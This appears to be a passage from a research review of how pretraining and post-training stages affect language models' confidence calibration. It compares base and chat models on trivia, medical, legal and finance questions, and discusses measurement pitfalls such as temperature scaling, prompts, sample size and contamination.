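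| Chat model | TriviaQA: agreement | TriviaQA: stated, one guess | TriviaQA: stated, four guesses | SciQ: agreement | SciQ: stated, one guess | SciQ: stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
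| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

For most of the models they tested, Tian and colleagues had no token probabilities, so they compared stated confidence with agreement between replies. Researchers still often cite the result as proof that a chat model's stated confidence is better than its token probabilities. The study also kept each commercial model's default settings, and Claude's default left out less likely words, which would have made its replies agree more often. On SciQ, much of the improvement came from making the model consider alternatives. With a single guess, stated confidence did worse than agreement for both Claude models.

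Later results are mixed. Kim and Kang used the same request for a guess and a probability on newer, smaller models, and measured actual token probabilities. Stated confidence was worse calibrated on average, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.43 against about 0.31 for token probabilities. In 8 of the 20 combinations, which measure was better depended on the prompt they placed before the answer when reading its token probability. Stated confidence was also only about six points higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model.

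Tian and colleagues tested only chat models, so their study can't show how post-training changed stated confidence. The two studies that compared base and chat models on this point have conflicting results. Proskurina and colleagues found that the chat model's stated confidence was often closer to its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite: average ECE for stated percentages rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the chat models. They asked about all four options on each question, so a model that answered "100%" every time would have scored 0.75. Their test mainly measured whether models gave wrong answers low percentages, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked about the answer the model had chosen.

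### What one temperature setting can undo

A high ECE may look as if post-training has destroyed the model's ability to tell what it knows. It may only have exaggerated every probability by the same rule, in which case one correction can reverse it. Temperature scaling is that correction. It replaces the probability $p_i$ of each option with

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 concentrates them on the most probable options. Researchers usually choose $T$ by minimising cross-entropy loss on a separate set of questions with known answers. Changing $T$ doesn't change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

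Kadavath and colleagues tested a chat model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

Suppose a chat model answers 300 pharmacology questions with four options each. It is 65% confident in its answer on 100 of them, 90% on another 100 and 98% on the rest. It always splits the remaining probability evenly among the other three options. At 90% confidence, each of those options has a probability of 3.3%, so the model's answer is 27 times as likely as any one of them. A temperature of 2.5 reduces that ratio to $27^{1/2.5} = 3.74$, and the model's confidence to 3.74/(3.74 + 3), or 55%.

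| Questions | Right answers | Original confidence | Original gap (points) | Confidence at T = 2.5 | New gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 65% | +24 | 40% | −1 |
| 100 | 54 | 90% | +36 | 55% | +1 |
| 100 | 70 | 98% | +28 | 71% | +1 |

ECE falls from 0.29 to 0.01. AUROC stays at 0.63, because the model was already more confident on the questions it was more likely to get right. If its base model also had an AUROC of 0.63, post-training would have distorted how the model expressed its uncertainty without reducing its ability to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

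The drop in ECE isn't enough to show this, however. A second chat model could also get 165 of the 300 questions right but be 90% confident on every one. The same temperature would bring its ECE almost to zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5. If its base model gave lower confidence on hard questions than on easy ones, post-training removed that difference, and no temperature can restore it. A comparison therefore needs AUROC for both the base and the chat model.

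Plaut and colleagues found that chat models' token probabilities were consistently overconfident, but that the more accurate models gave lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. In the 2024 version of the paper, which tested 14 models, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered the questions barely better than chance, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models had higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.83) but not reliably lower calibration error.

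Fine-tuned models can retain useful information about their uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions to choose a confidence threshold below which a model would abstain, then gave one point for each right answer and subtracted two for each wrong one. Abstaining below that threshold raised Llama 3 8B's score from −24 to +10 points per 100 questions. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. Their results show that a lot of this information remains, but they did not test the base models, so fine-tuning may still have erased some of it.

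*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split inside the models. A simple readout of their internal activity gives well-calibrated estimates of whether an answer is right, but the models' stated confidence depends on almost entirely separate activity.

Real distortions are also less uniform than the one in the example. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had been through DPO. A temperature fitted on exam questions like those in the test gave an ECE of 0.022. But when they tested transfer from general instruction data to exams, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.178 to 0.251. A temperature that works on trivia could likewise fail on tax law. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that the distortion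 after RLHF varies from token to token, and they train a small add-on to choose a temperature for each one.

Changing the temperature does little to make a model's wording less confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models still preferred boosters to hedges at the maximum temperature. Even where a single temperature fully corrects the overconfidence, post-training still caused it, and the correction only means that the overconfidence is easier to fix.

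### "Base" models that have practised for the test

Mid-training can distort the comparison in either direction. If question-answer data had already made the base model overconfident, the difference between the base and chat models would understate the effect of training on such data. If practice on exam questions had instead made the base model better calibrated on exams, its good score would be weak evidence about the effect of ordinary web text.

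In Olmo 3's mid-training, for example, Ettinger and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in seven formats, which GPT-4o mini had written from Reddit discussions. These questions made up 5.9% of the mid-training tokens. Adding them raised the model's MMLU score by three points in a trial run. The mix also included examples from Tülu 3, a collection made for supervised fine-tuning. The developers replaced the chat markup in these examples with blank lines between messages, so a search for chat markup would miss them. Another 8% of the tokens came from reasoning written mostly by other models.

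A short final stage of pretraining can noticeably change a base model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model whose MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1% in the last 14 billion of its 1.1 trillion training tokens. One purpose of that stage was to prepare the model for post-training.

Some base models may have been trained on the test questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls contamination of the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models a substantial confound in early work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In some such cases, scores improved even when the rewards were random. A model that has memorised an exam will be confident and right on it, and so look well calibrated, but that calibration won't carry over to a patient's question. The book's examples are mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the Qwen models' MMLU results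 have the same flaw. One way to test this is to change the details of each question.

The best remedy for both problems is to test the model before and after mid-training. This is possible with OLMo 2 because its developers released thousands of intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the larger OLMo 2 base models are averages of several mid-trained copies. Averaging might also affect calibration, so researchers should test the individual copies too where they can.

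### Rewording the question and reasoning aloud

A chat model may look worse than its base model partly because it reacts more to the wording of a question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions to Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They collected 12 replies to each question, either all to one wording or spread across up to six paraphrases, and used the variation in meaning to predict which answers were wrong.

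The base model's lead over the chat model in AUROC roughly halved when Cox and colleagues used six paraphrases instead of one wording. On TriviaQA, the base model scored 0.875 and the chat model 0.792 with one wording, compared with 0.881 and 0.836 with six paraphrases. On Natural Questions, the lead fell from 0.097 to 0.048. Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but they measured only AUROC, so their result doesn't show whether paraphrasing makes a chat model less overconfident.

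It does suggest that post-training lost some information about uncertainty, or at least made it harder to recover. The number of replies may account for part of the remaining difference. If a chat model assigns 99% probability to its answer to one question and 99.99% to its answer to another, 12 replies will usually all agree in both cases, so they won't show which answer is more probable, even though the token probabilities do. Cox and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes agreement even more likely.

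Reasoning before answering can mislead in the opposite direction. Once a model has written "so the correct option is B", it will assign nearly 100% probability to "B" as the final letter, because it is repeating its conclusion. If the chat model reasons first and the base model answers immediately, the chat model will look far more overconfident for that reason alone. Measuring confidence by how often complete attempts agree avoids this problem, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models can be underconfident by that measure when they reason.

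Evidence is also mixed on whether reasoning before answering improves the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found that it did not. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) cites more recent work in which models trained to reason were better calibrated, but notes that these findings are observational. The comparison is safest when both models reason first or neither does. Results from models that answer immediately may not apply to current assistants that reason by default.

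### Small exams

Researchers interested in medicine or law often use the few hundred relevant questions from a general exam, and ECE is unreliable on so few. Even a perfectly calibrated model will get slightly more or fewer questions right in each confidence band than it should. For a band with $n$ questions at confidence $p$, the average size of this accidental gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

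Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some gap between its confidence and its accuracy by chance, and the gap tends to be larger when there are fewer questions. At 70% confidence, the average gap is about 8 percentage points for 20 questions and under 3 for 200. Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute size of the gap at each confidence level, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

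A small exam makes the base model look worse than it is but has little effect on the chat model. If the chat model's true gap is 20 points in every band, chance will make some measured gaps larger and others smaller, and its ECE will stay near 0.20. The base model's ECE could rise from 0 to 0.08. A small exam therefore tends to shrink a large difference between the two models, though it can easily create or reverse a small one.

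The choice of bands also matters. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that ECE can be higher or lower than the true error, and that the best number of bands grows with the number of questions. *V-ECE* (2026) adds that the result depends on where the bands begin and end. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each band, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used bands of equal width. With equal widths, an overconfident chat model may have nearly all its answers in the top band. The choice of bands may not matter much with enough questions. When Kim and Kang tried other ways of estimating ECE on sets of about 700 to 1,200 questions, the difference between stated and token confidence changed by less than 0.03.

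A simple check is to keep the model's confidences but mark each answer right or wrong at random, giving an answer at 70% confidence a 70% chance of being marked right. Repeating this many times shows the expected calibration error (ECE) a perfectly calibrated model would get on that exam. A published ECE no higher than this is not evidence of miscalibration.

### The models outsiders can't test

Leading companies release few base models, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. Even some developers who publish a chat model keep its base version private. Phi-4's base model, for example, is unavailable because of safety concerns, according to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025). Comparable base and chat versions are also harder to find among larger models. The study with the lists of 20 draws reports that at 70 billion parameters, the available versions often have different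 fine-tuning histories.

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. The main exceptions are OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 and the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, both from 2023 or earlier. Post-training has changed a great deal since then, and companies use different methods. The open-weight results show what post-training can do, but the assistants most people use could be much better or worse calibrated. Their makers could settle this without releasing any weights, by publishing calibration plots from before and after each training stage.

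### A checklist for published comparisons

The last column shows what each problem could do to the finding that post-training makes token probabilities overconfident.

| Subject | Question to ask | Could it reverse the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Did both models get the same instruction and the same number of examples? | Yes for free-text answers; with letters it mostly changes the size |
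| Letters | How much probability did the letters have before the division? | Yes, if it was only a few per cent |
| Accuracy | Does the paper give average confidence and accuracy separately? | Yes, if it relies on ECE alone |
| Measure | Did both models face the same measure of confidence, applied to the same answers? | Yes |
| Temperature | What happens to ECE with one temperature fitted on similar questions, and did AUROC fall? | No; this shows how much is repairable |
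| Mid-training | Had the base model practised on exams or conversations? | No, but it could overturn conclusions about ordinary web text |
| Paraphrase | Did the researchers use several wordings? | Not in Llama 2, where it halved the difference in AUROC |
| Reasoning | Did both models reason first, or neither? | Yes |
| Sample size | What would a perfectly calibrated model score on this exam? | Only if the difference is small |
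| Choice of models | Do the models resemble the assistant in question? | Unknown for most commercial models |

The finding is well supported for multiple-choice exams. ECE rose when both versions had the same prompt, it rose in a model whose accuracy did not change, and several of the increases were around 0.2 or more, too large to be chance even on a few hundred questions. The finding is less certain for free-text answers, where changing the prompt can turn underconfidence into overconfidence. The weakest inference is that ordinary web text produces good calibration, because the base models with good calibration may have learned it from exam questions in mid-training.

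## Results on medical, legal and finance questions

Most of the evidence so far comes from general exams and trivia. The pattern is the same on medical exam questions, where base models are fairly well calibrated and chat versions are far too confident. For law and finance, nobody seems to have published separate results for a base model and its chat version, so the only tests available are of finished chat models.

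### Medicine before and after post-training

The most closely matched results use MedMCQA, a public collection of more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the token probability of the chosen answer letter in three base models. In *SupportCal*, a different team, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), measured the chat versions of the same three models. Both teams used ten confidence bands.

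| Model | Base ECE | Chat ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.070 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.044 | 0.380 |

Comparing results across the two papers is risky because the teams may have worded their prompts differently. But both teams also tested the chat version of Gemma 3 27B and got similar ECEs, 0.289 and 0.301. Within their own paper, Luo, Wang and colleagues also compared the Llama 3 8B base model with three models that other developers had made from it. The base model had an ECE of 0.095, and the other models had much higher ECEs of 0.162, 0.170 and 0.233. The Qwen base figure is the least certain of the three, because the same number, with the same margin of error, also appears in the paper as the corrected result for a different model.

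Neither paper states how many questions it used. But the results varied by less than one percentage point between random splits of the data, so chance can't explain differences of 14 to 34 points.

On MedMCQA, the ECE of a version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.251 after DPO. It was 0.252 after subsequent reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Both teams aimed to correct chat models' overconfidence without labelled answers, using a method that depends on the base model's confidence roughly matching its accuracy. They choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This fails on questions where the two models pick different answers, which made up 29% of MedMCQA questions for the median pair. The base model gives little probability to the chat model's answer on these questions, so fitting to them raises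 the temperature too far and makes the chat model underconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues discard these questions, while Luo, Lin and colleagues keep them but give them less weight. The second method reduced the average ECE of 12 chat models from 0.319 to 0.051. Matching the base models' confidence could not have helped this much if medical text had made them badly overconfident.

### No matched pairs for law or finance

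Published comparisons of base models with their chat versions pool MMLU's subjects rather than reporting professional medicine, law and accounting separately. Luo, Wang and colleagues average over all 57 subjects, and the 285 questions that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to have used would include only five on professional law. Anyone with a base model and its chat version could compare them on the professional subjects in an afternoon, because MMLU already has a separate set of questions for each. Leng and colleagues tested professional questions before and after RLHF, but that is only one of the steps between a base model and its chat version. There also seem to be no published comparisons of base and chat models on bar exams or finance exams such as the CFA's.

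The answer key for MMLU's law questions is worth checking before running the comparison, because errors in it can make a model look overconfident. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) lists Professional Law among the five subjects with the most errors. If a tenth of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that knew all the law and was certain of its answers would score 90%, leaving a gap of 10 points between its confidence and its measured accuracy. Errors also affected rankings in virology, another of the five subjects, where one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first when the researchers counted only the sound questions.

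### Chat models on medical exams

The remaining studies tested only finished chat models, so they can show how overconfident an assistant is on medical questions but not which training stage caused the overconfidence.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine models on US medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset. The paper gives the number of questions as 2,522 in some places and 2,487 in others. Each model answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, though accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%.

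Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.09 to 0.35 for token probability and from 0.10 to 0.42 for stated confidence. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, and its stated confidence scored 0.10, the same as if it had stated 89% every time. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model that was right 56.5% of the time, was at the high end. Its stated confidence scored 0.42, barely better than the 0.435 it would have scored by claiming certainty on every question.

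Token probability was much more useful for spotting errors than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87 against 0.51 to 0.70. Llama 3.1 70B was right 96% of the time when it gave its answer letter a probability above 99%, and 59% of the time when the probability was lower. Bentegeac and colleagues picked each cut-off using the same questions they reported results on, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results. They recommend that clinicians and patients ignore a chatbot's own rating of its certainty.

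*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports different results for 12 models, one of them specialized for medicine. It used 655 questions from five specialties, each worded three ways, for a total of 1,965. Weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5 was right 49% of the time with an average confidence of 82%, and Qwen2 7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B were underconfident by 3 to 11 points.

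The prompt probably explains much of this. Omar and colleagues made each model divide 100% among the four options, so it had to estimate the chance that each of the other three was right. This looks like the same effect that Tian and colleagues found earlier, when asking for several guesses often made stated confidence more accurate. But the models' confidence still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. No model's confidence was more than six points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, and Qwen2 7B's was slightly higher when it was wrong.

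*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models with published medical results. Six commercial models answered 100 MedMCQA questions in each of 20 specialties. For each question, the models gave an explanation and an answer, then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated confidence |
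|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |

These are much lower than most of the earlier figures, and the true values for the best two may be lower still. Each ECE is an average over specialties with only 100 questions each, and with so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.05.

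The second prompt, which asked for confidence, may have made all six models look less overconfident than they are. It repeated the question and called the model's reply "the proposed answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are less confident in an answer that isn't labelled as their own, so the same models might be more overconfident if a patient asked "How sure are you?" in the middle of a chat. MedMCQA has also been public since 2022, and some of these models may have trained on it.

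All four studies included GPT-4o, and their results for it hardly look like descriptions of the same model.

| Study | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | MedMCQA | Token probability of the letter | – | ECE 0.212 |
| Boie and colleagues | MedMCQA | Rating of a "proposed answer" after an explanation | 85.7 | ECE 0.127 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | MedQA | Rating given along with the letter | 89 | Calibration error below 0.10 |
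| Omar and colleagues | Five specialties | 100% divided among four options | 73.8 | Underconfident by 11 points |

The teams may have tested different versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times. The differences in their results could also come from how they asked for confidence, as in Kim and Kang's tests.

### Law: facts about court cases

The main legal evidence is older and covers four chat models from 2023. Researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts and asked the models for facts such as who wrote the majority opinion or whether the court affirmed the lower court's decision. All four were overconfident, with a pooled expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The models rarely declined explicitly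 to answer.

Calibration was worse on harder questions and on cases from lower courts. Errors were also most common in district court cases and least common in Supreme Court cases, with a sharp drop for the most-cited tenth of Supreme Court cases. This roughly fits the once-seen result, since few pages mention an ordinary district court ruling.

A few names also came up repeatedly in the wrong answers. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 favoured Justice McLean. If models inherit inflated probabilities from pretraining, some answers must be overrepresented in the training text. That is plausible for Story, who is famous, but less so for McLean, who is less famous and best known for dissents. A base model that had learned only to overuse famous names would give Story a high probability on cases he had nothing to do with, but nobody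 ran this test on a base model.

All four models are long out of date. Newer models surely make fewer mistakes about well-known cases, but GPT-4's result shows that better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration.

### Finance: almost nothing

Finance has the least evidence of the three fields. There seem to be no studies comparable to the medical ones that measure calibration or abstention in general-purpose models on CFA-style, tax or accounting questions.

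The nearest substitute for finance questions is MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Luo, Lin and colleagues tested seven chat models on it and found an average ECE of 0.264 for token probability and 0.522 for stated confidence. The second figure is much worse than the average of 0.383 for stated confidence across their 12 models on medical questions. A question about the price of a bond is also a word problem, so models that answer it without working through the calculation may be similarly overconfident. But MathQA has no questions like whether someone should pay off a mortgage early, which depends on future interest rates and the person's job.

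### Does overconfidence follow the field or the difficulty?

If overconfidence comes from pretraining text, models should be more overconfident in fields whose texts hedge less. Going by the earlier counts, that might mean law. Results from separate studies can't test this. For example, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.099 on the court cases, and its stated confidence was 33 points above its accuracy on the clinical questions. But the two studies asked such different questions in such different ways that these figures are very weak evidence that its calibration is much worse in medicine than in law.

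Comparisons within one study are safer, and they mostly favour difficulty. On MedMCQA, ECE fell steadily as models got larger:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 0.504 | 0.380 | 0.301 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.324 | 0.273 | 0.206 |
| Yi-1.5 (6B, 9B, 34B) | 0.383 | 0.337 | 0.249 |

Models in one family were presumably trained on much the same medical text, so its tone can't explain why the smallest is so much more overconfident than the largest. The difference is that the larger models have more medical knowledge. The results on court cases are similar. District and appeals court opinions are the same kind of writing, but calibration was worse on cases from lower courts, where the models made more mistakes.

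The same pattern appears across medical specialties. Boie and colleagues found the lowest average ECE, 0.041, on questions about skin, where the models were also most accurate. The highest, 0.141, was in social and preventive medicine, where they were least accurate. The researchers warn that they didn't control for the difficulty or style of the questions. Textbooks on preventive medicine may hedge more than dermatology books, since they deal with risks and populations. If they do, the result is the reverse of what the pretraining explanation predicts.

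The same models are sometimes, but not always, worse calibrated on medical questions than on other questions. Llama 3 70B's ECE averaged 0.129 across MMLU's subjects and was 0.198 on MedMCQA. After a fitted temperature had removed most of the overconfidence, its Brier score was also worse on the medical questions, at 0.163 against 0.126, which suggests that it knew less of the material. Luo, Lin and colleagues tested six of the models in their study on both medical and mathematics exams, and the average ECE was 0.29 on each.

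*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside the professions. Across 20 models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities was higher on graduate-level science and mathematics problems than on MMLU, and instruction tuning increased it in most model families. Many of the tuned models gave almost all their probability to one answer letter, whatever the question.

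Overconfidence increases with difficulty because the chat models' confidence changes too little. If a model is 98% confident in every answer, its calibration error depends only on how often it is wrong, so it will look more overconfident on any harder exam. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the overconfidence, because the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested stayed calibrated even on the hard questions in SimpleQA. Their confidence fell when they were less likely to be right. Post-training is the most likely reason that the chat models' confidence doesn't fall enough.

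Accuracy doesn't fully explain calibration. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six models in the 2026 medical study but the second worst calibrated. Some differences in how developers train their models evidently affect calibration more than a few points of accuracy do.

None of these studies compared fields using questions of equal difficulty, which is necessary to test whether the field itself affects overconfidence. Suppose a chat model is 95% confident on every question and gets 85% of pharmacology questions right but only 65% of contract law questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points in pharmacology and 30 in contract law, even though the model is equally confident in both. A researcher could pick questions from each field that the model gets right equally often, and see whether its confidence still differs. Doing the same with the base model would show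 whether any difference existed before post-training. If the base model was already more confident in the field whose text has fewer hedges, that would support the pretraining explanation.

### Why exams understate the problem of advice

Multiple-choice exams can't test whether a chatbot notices that it needs more information, because each question contains everything needed to answer it. A bar exam question about the lawsuit deadline discussed earlier would say that the case is in federal court and how the defendant received the papers. A real defendant might mention neither, and a chatbot that then answered "30 days" would also have failed to notice that it needed to ask.

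*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 medical questions written to expose such reasoning. In 53 of them, one option was to seek more information. Many questions also paired a familiar clue with a fact that ruled out the usual conclusion. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which medical texts often link to brain bleeds, but was born without a brain. GPT-4o still treated a brain bleed as possible. Five physicians averaged 66% on the whole set, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%.

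The models also gave their answers more consistently than their accuracy justified. Part of this consistency may come from the settings. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times and measured how often the answers agreed, but they set the temperature to zero where they could and varied only the patient's age, by up to ten days. At that temperature a model always writes its most probable token, so a model that gives two options probabilities of 55% and 45% could choose the first nearly every time. The questions were also designed to mislead, so the error rate is a poor guide to how often the models would be wrong about ordinary patients. Models with high scores on standard medical exams often failed to recognize when they lacked information or when the usual answer didn't apply. Kim and colleagues suspect that this comes from learning common patterns in text, which would make pretraining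 the source, but they tested no base models.

Exam questions also lack the false premises that people's questions often contain. In the court-case experiment, the researchers asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled certain cases that it never overruled, and asked about dissents that the named judges never wrote. The models often supplied the details anyway. Llama 2 was the exception, but often because it wrongly said that a real judge or case did not exist.

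Guesses are also more likely to be right on a multiple-choice exam. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, so its average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than 75 percentage points. Without options to choose from, a guess at a case citation or a dose would almost never be right.

Advice also usually contains many claims. If a reply about a tax problem makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole reply is free of errors is only about 60%. A user who acts on all ten claims needs to know that overall chance, but a model could be perfectly calibrated on single exam questions without ever reporting it.

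The exam format can make models look worse in one respect, because it forces them to pick one answer. In a conversation, a chat model could hedge, describe two possibilities or ask which state the user lives in.

Calibration on open advice is hard to measure because someone has to decide which answers are right. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* uses only questions with fixed answers, since grading errors on open questions would be impossible to separate from errors in the model's confidence. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a client should settle, and both may be giving competent advice. The closest thing to an answer key for such a question might be the share of lawyers who would recommend each course.

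## Finding which stage of post-training changes confidence

Developers who want to fix overconfidence need to know which stage of post-training causes it. Preference fine-tuning has been the most widely suspected, since it is the stage that trains a model directly on what raters like. Developers can check this by measuring the same model's confidence after supervised fine-tuning, after preference fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The results implicate more stages than expected. Token probabilities can rise at every stage, while the evidence on hedges and boosters points mostly to preference fine-tuning.

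### One model after every stage

Tülu 3 is an openly documented recipe for turning Llama 3.1 8B into a chat model, and its developers released a copy of the model from each stage. Huang and colleagues asked all four copies 22,267 trivia questions and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third. Entropy is calculated over the possible first tokens of the answer, and lower entropy means more certainty.

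| Stage | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Share of confident answers that were wrong (%) | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4 | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8 | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12 | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13 | 1.94 |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 258, then 621, then 852. These counts alone exaggerate the problem because confident right answers also became much more common. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure, and it roughly tripled. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about four percentage points to that share, and reinforcement learning added about two. Entropy fell most during supervised fine-tuning.

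The steady rise in the share of confident answers that were wrong is better evidence of overconfidence than the final level of 13%. The answers were about three tokens long, and three tokens at 0.95 each give the whole answer a probability of only 0.86. A calibrated model could therefore be wrong on up to 14% of the answers at the threshold, though on fewer of those above it.

Part of the first jump may also come from the prompt. In their tests of other models, Huang and colleagues gave base models a plain document with two solved examples, and chat models the chat template. When they removed the template from the chat version of Llama 3 8B, its confident errors fell from 637 to 108. The base model made 18, so removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase. The same change eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral 7B and two thirds in Qwen3 8B. Huang and colleagues conclude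 that most of the increase comes from the model's weights, but their figures support that only for Mistral, and only narrowly. If they tested the Tülu models with the same prompts, the template accounts for some of the rise from 63 to 258.

The paper's totals also vary between tables. Qwen3 8B's chat version has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

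The Llama 3.1 8B model described earlier went through the same stages, but its results on medical exam questions were different. DPO raised its ECE, but reinforcement learning did not. The effect of reinforcement learning, the last stage, therefore seems to depend on the questions.

### Supervised fine-tuning depends on its examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so one might expect it to preserve calibration or even improve it. In the Qwen3 4B experiment from *Know When You're Wrong*, supervised fine-tuning on examples from seven tasks improved calibration, reducing average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. It also raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse in the same experiment.

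Differences in the training examples probably explain why the Qwen model became better calibrated while the Tülu model produced more confident errors. The Qwen model trained on the same kinds of task as the test, including judging whether an answer was correct, so it could learn how often it was right on such questions. The Tülu 3 collection has about 940,000 examples of many kinds, and learning to match them doesn't teach a model how often it will be wrong about the director of an obscure film. The 2023 study *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, which found most of the damage to calibration at this stage, also used general-purpose examples.

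Developers who want to use supervised fine-tuning to calibrate a legal assistant may therefore need to train it on legal questions it sometimes gets wrong. Training it on polished conversations with lawyers might not improve calibration, or might make it worse.

Instruction-tuning examples could also teach a model to avoid hedging. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges and boosters in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes 2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all but Tülu 3. But in every set except Aya, most of the markers were neutral or ambiguous, so the comparison depends on a minority of them. The list of boosters included "should", which is common in advice. "You should let the dough rest" expresses no particular certainty, so some of the apparent boosters may just be instructions.

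Tülu 3 has the most cautious wording of the four datasets but still shows a rise in confident errors, so boosters in the examples can't be the only reason that supervised fine-tuning raises token probabilities. The count also leaves out plain statements, which presumably make up most of an assistant's sample answers.

### Preference fine-tuning and the choice of words

*Relying on the Unreliable* has the most direct evidence on wording. It compares three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than boosters, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2's chat models showed the same reversal from their base versions, but they had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison separates the two stages.

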